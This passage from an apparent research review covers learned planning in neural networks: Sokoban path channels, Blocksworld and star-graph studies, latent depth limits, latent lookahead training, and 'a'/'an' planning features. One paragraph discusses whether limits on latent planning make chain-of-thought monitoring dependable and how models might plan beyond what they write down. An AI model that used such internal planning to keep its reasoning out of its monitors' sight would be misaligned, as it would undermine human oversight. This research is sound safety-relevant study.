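These results show that a plan exists and affects behaviour, but not how the network's weights produce it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. In certain channels, a high number at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Twenty of the network's 96 channels represent box movements in this way, ten represent the player's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

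Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the box channels directly redirected the player in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than using the earlier probe had. The researchers suggest that the probe had given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not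 drive it.

The layer's update rule shows how a path can grow. Each layer computes several gates, which control what it stores and passes on. The output gate is

*o* = tanh(*W*<sub>e</sub> ∗ *e* + *W*<sub>1</sub> ∗ *h*<sub>below</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub> ∗ *h*<sub>previous</sub> + *b*)

Here *e* is an encoding of the visible board, *h*<sub>below</sub> holds the activations of the layer below, *h*<sub>previous</sub> holds the layer's own activations from the previous tick, and ∗ means applying a kernel at every square. The layer multiplies *o* by a function of its stored memory to get its new activations. The first term lets walls, boxes and targets start or stop a path. The next two terms let a path on one square spread to its neighbours.

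Many of the kernels in those two terms do this. When a square has a high value in the box-down channel, a forward kernel raises the value at the square below, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel raises the value at the square above, where the box would have come from. Turn kernels pass activation between channels, for example from box-down to box-right. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so paths tend to continue in a line until something stops them. The kernels thus encode where each push takes a box, which is part of a model of the game, even though training never supplied a model.

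### One small board

The board at the start of this section has two equally short solutions, which the path channels would represent as follows.

| Route | Box-down channel active at | Box-right channel active at |
|---|---|---|
| Down, then right | B2, B3 | B4, C4 |
| Right, then down | D2, D3 | B2, C2 |

At first, the encoding of the board activates both channels at the box's square, B2. It also activates the box-right channel at C4 and the box-down channel at D3, because either push would put the box on the target, D4.

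The forward kernels then extend the downward path from B2 to B3, while the backward kernels extend the path at C4 back to B4. A turn kernel connects the two, because a box pushed down from B3 lands on B4, where it has to start moving right. The other route forms the same way at the same time. Negative contributions from the walls and the target stop both paths from extending past them.

Now both channels are active at B2, but the box can't go both ways. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small advantage for one grows until the others shut down. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. On a board they tested with the same kind of tie, the downward route won, apparently because the box-down channel reinforces itself a little more strongly than the box-right channel. The network settled the choice at the box's square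 by the end of the second step. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the two channels inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

The network then has to turn the plan for the box into a plan for the player. To push the box down from B2, the player must stand on B1, so a kernel copies the box-down path into an agent-down channel one square higher. Other kernels find a path from the player's position at A1 to B1. Another set of channels picks out the planned move at the player's square and spreads it across the whole grid, where the output layer reads it. After each move, the new positions of the player and the box cancel the part of the path just completed.

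### Dropping a bad branch

The kernels that extend paths also help remove paths that reach a dead end. In one 20×20 level, the network was building a path backward from the target and reached a square where the path could continue straight up or turn. It went up because the straight kernel was stronger. The path then hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall.

The second wall produced a strong negative value in the box-right channel. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so this value travelled back along the path towards the junction and weakened the branch. The alternative branch could then become active and eventually met the path coming forward from the box.

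To check this explanation, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. The branch remained, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a path had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term ones. In the short-term channels, negative values also come from competition between directions, so walls explain fewer of the changes there.

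### Whether the network searches

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on this point. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how much work a standard search program needed on the same level.

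The later findings favour calling this search in the sense this report uses, because the network develops competing routes and a known mechanism selects among them. But the selection depends on activation strength, a crude measure of a route's quality. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was two squares short of completion, the network selected the longer one, whose activation was stronger at the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it selected the shorter one. The network normally selects short routes because they connect first, and it does not appear to compare their lengths.

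Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path activations as a learned value function, so they call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The path activations rank options, but they leave out the training reward's penalty for each step. Whether this ranking amounts to pursuing a goal depends largely on how strict a definition one uses.

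### How complete the account is

Few other accounts of learned planning trace the process from the first marks on the board to the chosen move. The explanation is also based on weights that the network applies to every board, whereas an attribution graph of a language model describes a single prompt. The researchers found similar channels and extension kernels in four other networks they trained separately, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them.

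The account also helped them repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, paths faded before they reached their destination. Multiplying the kernels that update the layers' memory by 1.2 let the network solve winding levels of up to 25×25 squares, where it had previously failed beyond 15×15. A factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on one large board, so the repair has narrow limits. (For boards of these sizes, the researchers replaced the output layer, which accepts only one size, with a small probe.)

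Large parts of the network remain unexplained. Twenty-one channels have no label, and many others have only approximate labels. The researchers cannot say what makes the network leave one box to work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the player one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The worked examples of path-building mostly follow one box, so they do not explain how the network assigns four boxes to four targets.

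### What depends on recurrence and the grid

Pacing would be useless without recurrence, which lets the DRC keep a plan between moves and improve it while the board stays the same. Repeated ticks within a move seem less important, since Bush and colleagues found similar maps in a DRC with nine layers and only one tick per move.

They also found preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network that passes each board through a stack of layers once and keeps no memory between moves. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and probes for the player's movements up to about the sixteenth. Successive layers can therefore perform some of the computation that the DRC spreads over successive ticks. But the ResNet always produces the same output for the same board, so giving it extra time before a move cannot improve its choice.

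The grid matters more for the path-channel mechanism. A push moves a box to a neighbouring square, and a kernel that shifts activation by one square can represent that push anywhere on the board. Bush and colleagues tried the DRC on one other game, a small version of Pac-Man that also has a grid. Their original probe for the player's route found little, and a version limited to the next 16 steps gave clearer but ambiguous results.

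Attending to earlier hidden states partly substitutes for recurrence in a language model, but the model has no comparable substitute for the grid. Moving to an adjacent square is the same small shift everywhere on a Sokoban board, while the words that could lead to a planned word depend on the meaning and grammar of the whole sentence.

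## Blocks and graphs: planning puzzles given to language models

Planning puzzles written as text resemble both board games and ordinary prose. They have fixed rules and often a single best solution, like chess and Sokoban, but a language model receives them as a list of facts.

### Small Blocksworld puzzles

In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks to match a goal arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the usual rules: the planner can hold only one block at a time, and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

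Suppose white, grey, red and blue blocks are stacked in that order from the top, while a black block and a green block stand alone. The goal is to have grey on black. The shortest plan has four steps: pick up white, put it on the table, pick up grey, put it on black. The first two steps are needed only to clear white off grey so that grey can be moved.

A planner can solve any such puzzle by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

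*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find such plans inside language models. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, which each have about 7 billion parameters, on 567 puzzles. Each puzzle had four to six coloured blocks and a plan of two, four or six steps. For each step, the prompt included the correct earlier steps, and the model only had to fill in a blank, such as the colour after "pick-up". On six-step puzzles with six blocks, Llama completed 61% of plans and Vicuna 63%. The researchers analysed 400 of the puzzles that the models solved.

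The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that supply the answer. At the last token before the blank, they converted the output of each attention part and each MLP directly into a word and compared it with the model's final answer. The attention outputs matched more often, especially between layers 15 and 20, where the answer settled. To find out where attention got its information, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the prediction depends on it. The goal description and the most recent steps had the most influence.

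Men and colleagues then trained probes to predict later steps. At step 1, a probe predicted the answer to step 6 with 51% accuracy, and accuracy was higher for nearer steps. The information built up through the early layers and was available in the middle and upper layers. They conclude that the models encode a few short-term decisions in advance.

The probe might have done this well even if the model had no plan. In the example above, the last answer is "black", and the prompt already contains the goal "grey on black". A probe could therefore learn to pick out the end of the plan from the goal description, whether or not the model had worked out the steps in between. The test set was also small, at about 80 puzzles.

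Another experiment tested whether the models use their earlier decisions. Men and colleagues blocked attention to the colours in all earlier steps, then restored it for one step at a time. Restoring only step 2 raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence that the models are not choosing greedily, one step at a time. But even a greedy planner needs information about which blocks it has already moved, and the text of the earlier steps contains it. A more direct test would replace the representation of a future step and check whether the present choice changes, as the patching experiments on Leela did.

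### How close reasoning models come to the shortest plan

Newer models solve far larger puzzles when they can reason at length before answering. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles whose shortest plan they could calculate. In most of them, each tower contains at most one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The shortest plan then has

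*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1)

steps, where *n* is the number of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b*. Each covering block takes two steps to move to the table, and each goal block except the lowest takes two more to put in place. In one puzzle, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

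LAMA, a planning program that runs faster by not guaranteeing the shortest plan, reached its limit at about 25 goal blocks. A program that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the puzzles within 60 seconds. Gemini found shortest plans for some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks.

The study's abstract describes this as tracking the optimum with "near-perfect precision", but according to its totals, Gemini solved about 58% of the puzzles in this set and found the shortest plan in 21%, so only about a third of its valid plans were optimal. When each tower contained two goal blocks, Gemini still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan in only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini plans most efficiently when it can deal with each tower separately. A short program written for these puzzles could also take advantage of this, which makes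 the comparison with search programs less impressive.

Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the puzzles as abstract graphs, in which the model detaches and reattaches numbered nodes, to test whether Gemini depended on familiar facts about blocks. Gemini still found shortest plans for many of the graph puzzles, so it does not rely only on memorised Blocksworld solutions. It began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150.

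The researchers consider two explanations of how Gemini does this. It may simulate an algorithm in its reasoning text, tracing which blocks lie above each goal block and removing them in order. Or its activations for blocks in the same tower may lie close together, which would let it find the right tower by distance without checking every fact in a shuffled list.

Bohnet and colleagues favour simulation as the explanation. The length of the reasoning grew in proportion to the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step, and summaries of the reasoning list the blocks to remove. The token count is weaker evidence than it seems, because any method that drafts the plan in words would use more tokens for a longer plan. Earlier work on the geometric explanation found a geometric arrangement of the graph only when a model learned the graph during training, not when it read the graph in a prompt.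 It remains unknown whether geometry also helps, because Bohnet and colleagues could see token counts and summaries but not activations.

### Working back from the goal

To study latent planning, researchers need a puzzle that the model must answer without writing out its reasoning, such as finding a path through a graph. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. A tree is a graph that branches out from a root, with only one path from the root to any other node.

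In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges, a goal and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

A smaller tree shows how the network does this. Its edges are A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G and F→H. The root is A and the goal is H, so the correct path is A, C, F, H. The first choice is the hard part, because the edges A→B and A→C alone don't show which branch leads to H. The network solves this by backward chaining, starting at the goal and climbing towards the root.

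The first layer copies the start node of each edge to the position of its end node, so the token for H in "F→H" now also contains information about F. The table shows what happens at the last position in the prompt, where the network has to predict the node after A.

| Layer | What the attention head does | Node reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal to the last position | H |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in H and copies its start | F |
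| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in F and copies its start | C |

C is a child of A, so the network writes C. The first layer prepares the edges and the other five each climb one edge, so this method works for goals up to five edges away.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, however much they differ elsewhere. When the researchers swapped outputs between such trees, the network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges. Unlike ordinary patching, this supports a specific claim about what layer 3's output contains.

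For longer paths, the network uses tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. While the last position climbs from the goal, these positions climb from other nodes, and the network then joins the overlapping pieces of path. Patching the working-memory positions after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones. The last two layers also use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end is less likely to lead to the goal.

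The transformer is looking ahead, because it uses later nodes to choose the next one. Its climb from the goal is not search, because each node has only one edge leading back towards the root and there are no alternative paths to compare. The Sokoban network also extends paths backward from its targets, but it can do so over several moves, while the transformer must choose its next node within six layers.

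Brinkmann and colleagues do not claim that large language models use the same mechanism. They trained their network only on trees, gave it different tokens for the start and end of an edge, and analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root. A model can also write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers to compute them. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal to the root, then reverse it.

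### Why training may fail to teach look-ahead

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a similar puzzle that models do not learn to solve through ordinary training. The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch, which is the goal.

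Suppose the centre is 7 and the branches are 7→4→9→2 and 7→5→1→8. If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. As in the tree, only the first choice is hard, and it becomes easy if the model works back from 8 to 1 to 5.

Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In the star graph, this reveals most of the answer. To predict 1, the model only has to find the one edge that leaves the previous node, 5. It can predict 8 from 1 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

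Once a model has learned the cheat, it makes no errors on the later nodes, so training on them no longer teaches it the path back from the goal. Only the first node, 5, still requires look-ahead. To get it right, the model must carry out every backward step correctly, and a partly correct chain scores no better than a guess. If each of *l* steps has *c* possible operations, the model may have to find one correct combination among *c*<sup>*l*</sup>. With ten operations and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations.

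The experiments fit this explanation. The researchers trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a single shape: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba model, which is not a transformer. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right branch about as often as they would have by guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed the branch from that node to its end, even if it did not lead to the goal.

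Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the correct answer tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but on some of the easier graphs they learned it and could solve new examples. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as it would if it were working back from the goal. Second, they trained models to write the path in reverse. This greatly improved learning, even for models trained from scratch, which shows that the models can learn the individual steps.

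How much teacher forcing contributes to the failure is less certain. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that models fail even with two branches, and treats teacher forcing as a hypothesis about the cause. Brinkmann and colleagues also showed that look-ahead can emerge under next-token training. Two differences between the tasks probably explain much of why their model succeeded where path-star models fail. In their trees, a node on the path can have two children, so the previous node does not always reveal the next one. The remaining distance also shrinks with every node on the path, so the network can learn from short problems before it masters long ones.

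Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that stories could pose the same problem. An author may have to invent a character's past before writing the conflict that depends on it, even if the reader learns about that past later. A model trained on finished stories is given both the conflict and the past before it has to predict the resolution, so it might learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to prepare for them.

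### The depth ceiling

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs to measure how many steps of latent planning a model can learn. The models write only the first node after the centre, so they can't learn the cheat from later answer tokens. The depth *m* is the number of edges from the centre to the goal, and *k* is the number of branches. The researchers left out *m* = 2 because the answer is then the node next to the goal.

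Because guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, the researchers convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A skill score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. An accuracy of 70% gives a score of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as planning at a given depth if its score is clearly above chance for at least one of five numbers of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). The researchers trained a fresh copy of each model at each depth, starting from 3 and stopping when the model failed, so no copy could learn easy cases first. GPT-5.4 is not open to fine-tuning, so they instead gave it three solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). They also turned off its hidden reasoning.

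| Model | Training graphs at each depth | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three examples in the prompt) | 7 |

Larger models could handle more branches, but only slightly more depth. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches even at depth 3, while every fine-tuned language model solved them. But GPT-4o's maximum depth was only two steps greater than the small transformer's. Graph size does not explain the limit, because GPT-4o solved graphs with 31 nodes (ten branches at depth 3) but failed on graphs with 13 (two branches at depth 6). Giving the small transformer up to 32 layers, more attention heads or larger activations did not raise its depth limit.

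Training usually went through two stages. A model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is right once in *k* attempts. It then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect performance or stayed at chance on new graphs, as the small transformer did while memorising its training graphs. One would expect such a jump if a partly correct chain of steps earns no reward. The failures at depth 4 and beyond also show that removing the Clever Hans cheat is not enough, because a model with only the first node to learn from still has to find every step at once.

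The exact limits are less certain than the table suggests. At depth 5, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but not with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o failed with four. This unevenness suggests that chance in training affects results near the limit. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 graphs because of the cost. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise its limit but doubt that data alone would remove it. The result for GPT-5.4 is a lower bound, since fine-tuning matched or improved on few-shot prompting in the other language models.

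Attention patterns give some evidence of how the small transformer solves the task. When it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre, and moved backwards from the goal over successive layers. When it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly over the graph. The pattern in the successful cases resembles the backward chaining that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the attention.

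### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

A model that fails at depth 6 may be unable to carry out six steps in one forward pass, or it may be able to but never find the strategy during training. Xu and colleagues distinguished these explanations by training models at one depth and testing them at others. Models trained on depth 6 never rose above chance, but models trained on depth 5 performed above chance at depth 6 and beyond. The researchers give eight as the greatest depth reached this way, but in their detailed results GPT-4o reaches four steps beyond its training depth, which would make the greatest depth nine.

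Other ways of training point to the same difference. Language models taught to write the path back from the goal learned to solve graphs of depth 20 within about 20 training updates. The researchers then taught the small transformer to write the path and gradually removed the written steps, so that it had to do them internally. With two branches it reached depth 6, twice the depth it had learned to solve unaided, but with three or more branches it still failed beyond depth 3. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard graphs and found that they could look ahead at least 15 steps in one pass with near-perfect performance.

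Models are also limited in how well they can carry out a strategy. Performance declined as the test graphs became deeper, and many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, as if the model had worked backward from the goal but stopped too soon. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

Xu and colleagues argue that a depth limit supports monitoring a model's chain of thought, because a model that can't plan many steps internally has to write them down. The distinction between discovering a strategy and executing it weakens this argument. They deliberately excluded easy versions of the task from training, whereas ordinary training data probably contain problems of many depths. A model that learned a strategy from easy problems could then carry out longer plans than the discovery limit suggests. However, star graphs with random labels involve repeating one simple operation, and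 a plan that combines different kinds of steps may be harder to learn. The depths in the table are best read as limits on what models learn from final answers alone, at a single level of difficulty.

### Training a model to look ahead

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, tried to supply the missing training signal. Their method, latent lookahead, lets a model compute several steps ahead before it writes the next token. At chosen positions, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, without converting it to a token, and repeats this τ times. The τ hidden states can all attend to one another, so what the model computes about a later token can change its prediction of the next one.

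During training, each hidden state has to predict a different future token. If *x*<sub>≤i</sub> is the text so far and *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>τ</sub> are the extra hidden states, the added error at position *i* is

−Σ<sub>j=1…τ</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>i+j</sub> | *x*<sub>≤i</sub>, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>τ</sub>)

The model makes these predictions without seeing the correct tokens between *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>i+j</sub>, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat there. Teacherless training also removed the cheat, but gave the model no extra computation.

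The researchers illustrate the benefit with a 4×4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A model that writes the cells in order therefore has to work out the later cell before it fills in the first.

They compared latent lookahead with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions for computation but do not train it to predict future tokens there. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. ProsQA is a set of multi-step logic questions.

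| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Ordinary training | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |

The gain over pause tokens on 9×9 Sudoku suggests that the model has to learn what to compute at the extra positions, not just have more positions. On mazes, the gain was only 2 points over pause tokens and 3 over ordinary training. Noci and colleagues report that the hidden states can represent several possible continuations at once, which is necessary for search but not sufficient.

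Latent lookahead needs a separate forward pass for each extra hidden state, so it gives a transformer some of the recurrence that the Sokoban network has.

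## One word ahead: choosing "a" or "an", and completing code

English grammar often requires looking only one word ahead, while a star graph can require many steps of look-ahead. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is correct because "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. A model that was about to write "bookkeeper" would need "a", so to choose the article reliably, it must already have some information about the noun.

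Choosing "a" or "an" to fit a coming noun is the shortest plan that can meet Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. The noun is two tokens ahead, and only the article has to be chosen to fit it. Such a plan is also easy to learn in training, because information about the noun helps to predict the very next token. That information may therefore be what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb.

### Three agreement tasks

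Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks of this kind.

| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el / la (Spanish "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

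The answer was "an" in 105 of the 458 article prompts. All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", meaning they predicted it in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never predicted "an". Recall of "an" was higher for the 4B model and higher again for the 8B model, but only the 14B model exceeded 0.8. In the verb task, the two smallest models failed on "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models made no errors.

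The small models could often produce the right answer even though they failed to prepare for it. After the wrong verb, they still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B model was more likely to change the number to fit the verb.

### From "accountant" to "an"

In a typical feature circuit from the 14B model, features for accounting are active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, "acc". These activate features that promote an article, and the model writes "an". The accounting features don't seem specific to planning, since they also respond to the word in ordinary text.

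To test the circuit on many prompts, Hanna and Ameisen used a fixed rule to select planning features. A feature had to be active at the last word of the prompt. It also had to either promote the planned word or its beginning, or respond most strongly to ten texts of which at least five contained that word. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

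Zeroing the features lowered the probability of "an", and amplifying them raised it sharply. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not raise it. Neither zeroing nor amplifying the original features had much effect on prompts that required "a". This difference makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses information about the noun only to override that default. A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of planning.

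Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have at least part of the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits nascent. The two models had many active planning features when they got "an" right and far fewer when they got it wrong. The smallest models had few active in either case, and the 14B model had many in both. So the middle-sized models seem to fail partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough in time. Their connections from noun to article may also be weaker, but the researchers did not test this.

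Results on the Spanish task were much worse. Recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them. Some of those features represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is weak in Spanish.

They had more success with ten prompts in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, as in "four *head* of cattle". They replaced one prompt's planning features with another's and checked whether the measure word changed to match. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%.

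### Could something simpler explain the article?

Hanna and Ameisen's results imply that planning features influence the choice of article mostly through intermediate features, such as those that promote an article. The influence could also have been direct. If the vector for "accountant" happened to point in nearly the same direction as the one that produces "an", the noun feature would raise the article's probability by itself, and the model would need only a general tendency to write some article at that point. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features at their usual values, which left only the direct effect. Zeroing the planning features did less damage than when other features could respond, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

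The researchers also amplified the same noun features in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This supports the view that the noun feature does not make the article more likely by itself. It also means that a model can represent a noun without preparing for it.

A different objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that spans two tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first half of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog left", and that this phrase is much less likely to be stored as a unit. Zeroing and amplifying the features for "1" affected the choice of "is", just as changing the noun features had affected the choice of "an".

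The reply is convincing but limited, because the two controls are strongest in different tasks. Direct effects were somewhat larger for verbs than for articles. In the Chinese task, direct effects were about half the size of the full effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

### How the sound of a noun determines its article

A feature for "accountant" is not enough to choose "an" unless the model also knows how the word sounds. Spelling is an imperfect guide, since English has "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this information in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. (Allomorphs are different forms of the same unit of language, such as "a" and "an".)

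Researchers trained a classifier on token embeddings, the vectors that a network looks up for its input tokens before the first layer. The classifier learned to separate words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound, using only words whose first letter matches their first sound. On the exceptions, it classified 41 of 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen 2.5 and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When the researchers removed the direction that the classifier had found, a second classifier could not recover the distinction.

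To find out whether the models use this direction, the researchers invented tokens with embeddings of the form

*z*(*α*) = *z̃* + *αd*

Here *d* is the direction for sound, *z̃* is a randomly drawn embedding with its component along *d* removed, and *α* sets how vowel-like the token is. Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented token as the noun. As *α* increased, all three models shifted from "a" to "an". They can't have memorised which article goes with the token, because it never appeared in training.

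In this test the prompt already contains the noun, so the model does not have to choose one. Kim and Lee also report that when a model has to choose the article, it predicts the coming noun and uses that noun's sound. Even their 1B model could match an article to a noun, while Qwen-3 1.7B never wrote "an" when it had to work out the noun from a description. Small models may have more trouble settling on the noun early enough than matching the article to it.

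### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues looked for the same kind of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", in which one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a". They steered in both directions, which gave them 20 ordered pairs. For each noun, they used 18 questions that strongly suggested it, 13 to build the steering vector and 5 to test it. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

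The researchers built the steering vectors as they had for rhymes and added each one at a single position near the end of the question. In all 23 models, the target noun appeared more often and the articles shifted in the expected direction. On the strongly suggestive questions, though, the target noun appeared much less often than when the question itself called for it. The researchers infer that the plan for an answer is spread over several positions and layers.

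The choice of questions weakens the shift in articles as evidence of backward planning. The answers to the "whale" questions all begin with "a", and the answers to the "elephant" questions all begin with "an". The steering vector could therefore contain a preference for an article as well as for the noun, and the experiment had no control to separate the two.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B comes closer to separating them. It used questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer was always 1 or 3, and the response began "Now there". Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to "1" in 9.0%. On one prompt, it produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone did not cause the change in number.

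Steering from 1 towards 3, by contrast, changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. The vector seems to have altered the verb without altering the planned answer. The experiment supports planning on some prompts, but it also shows that a model's choice of verb can shift independently of the number it then writes.

These results appear to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest models never chose "an". The prompts may explain part of the difference. Maar and colleagues kept only easy questions and put two solved examples before each, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane". The Qwen-3 prompts had a single random example, which usually contained "a".

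### Planning and improvising in code

Code imposes similar constraints over longer distances. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on short Python tasks. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features much as transcoders do. A feature counts as planning if it strongly promotes a later token and subtracting it changes the output in three ways: the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later one changes, and the later token disappears. If the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, it counts as improvisation. The researchers labeled a case "can't say" when the later token already appeared in the prompt or when the subtraction produced nonsense, such as endless quotation marks. Because there are so many features, the researchers first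 narrowed the search to those that contributed to the next token, then tested groups that promoted the same later token.

They took 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model (the version trained to follow requests) had solved. Three of them illustrate what the method detected.

| Task | Original code | Planned token | Code after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second value | `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])` | 1 | `sorted(marks)` |
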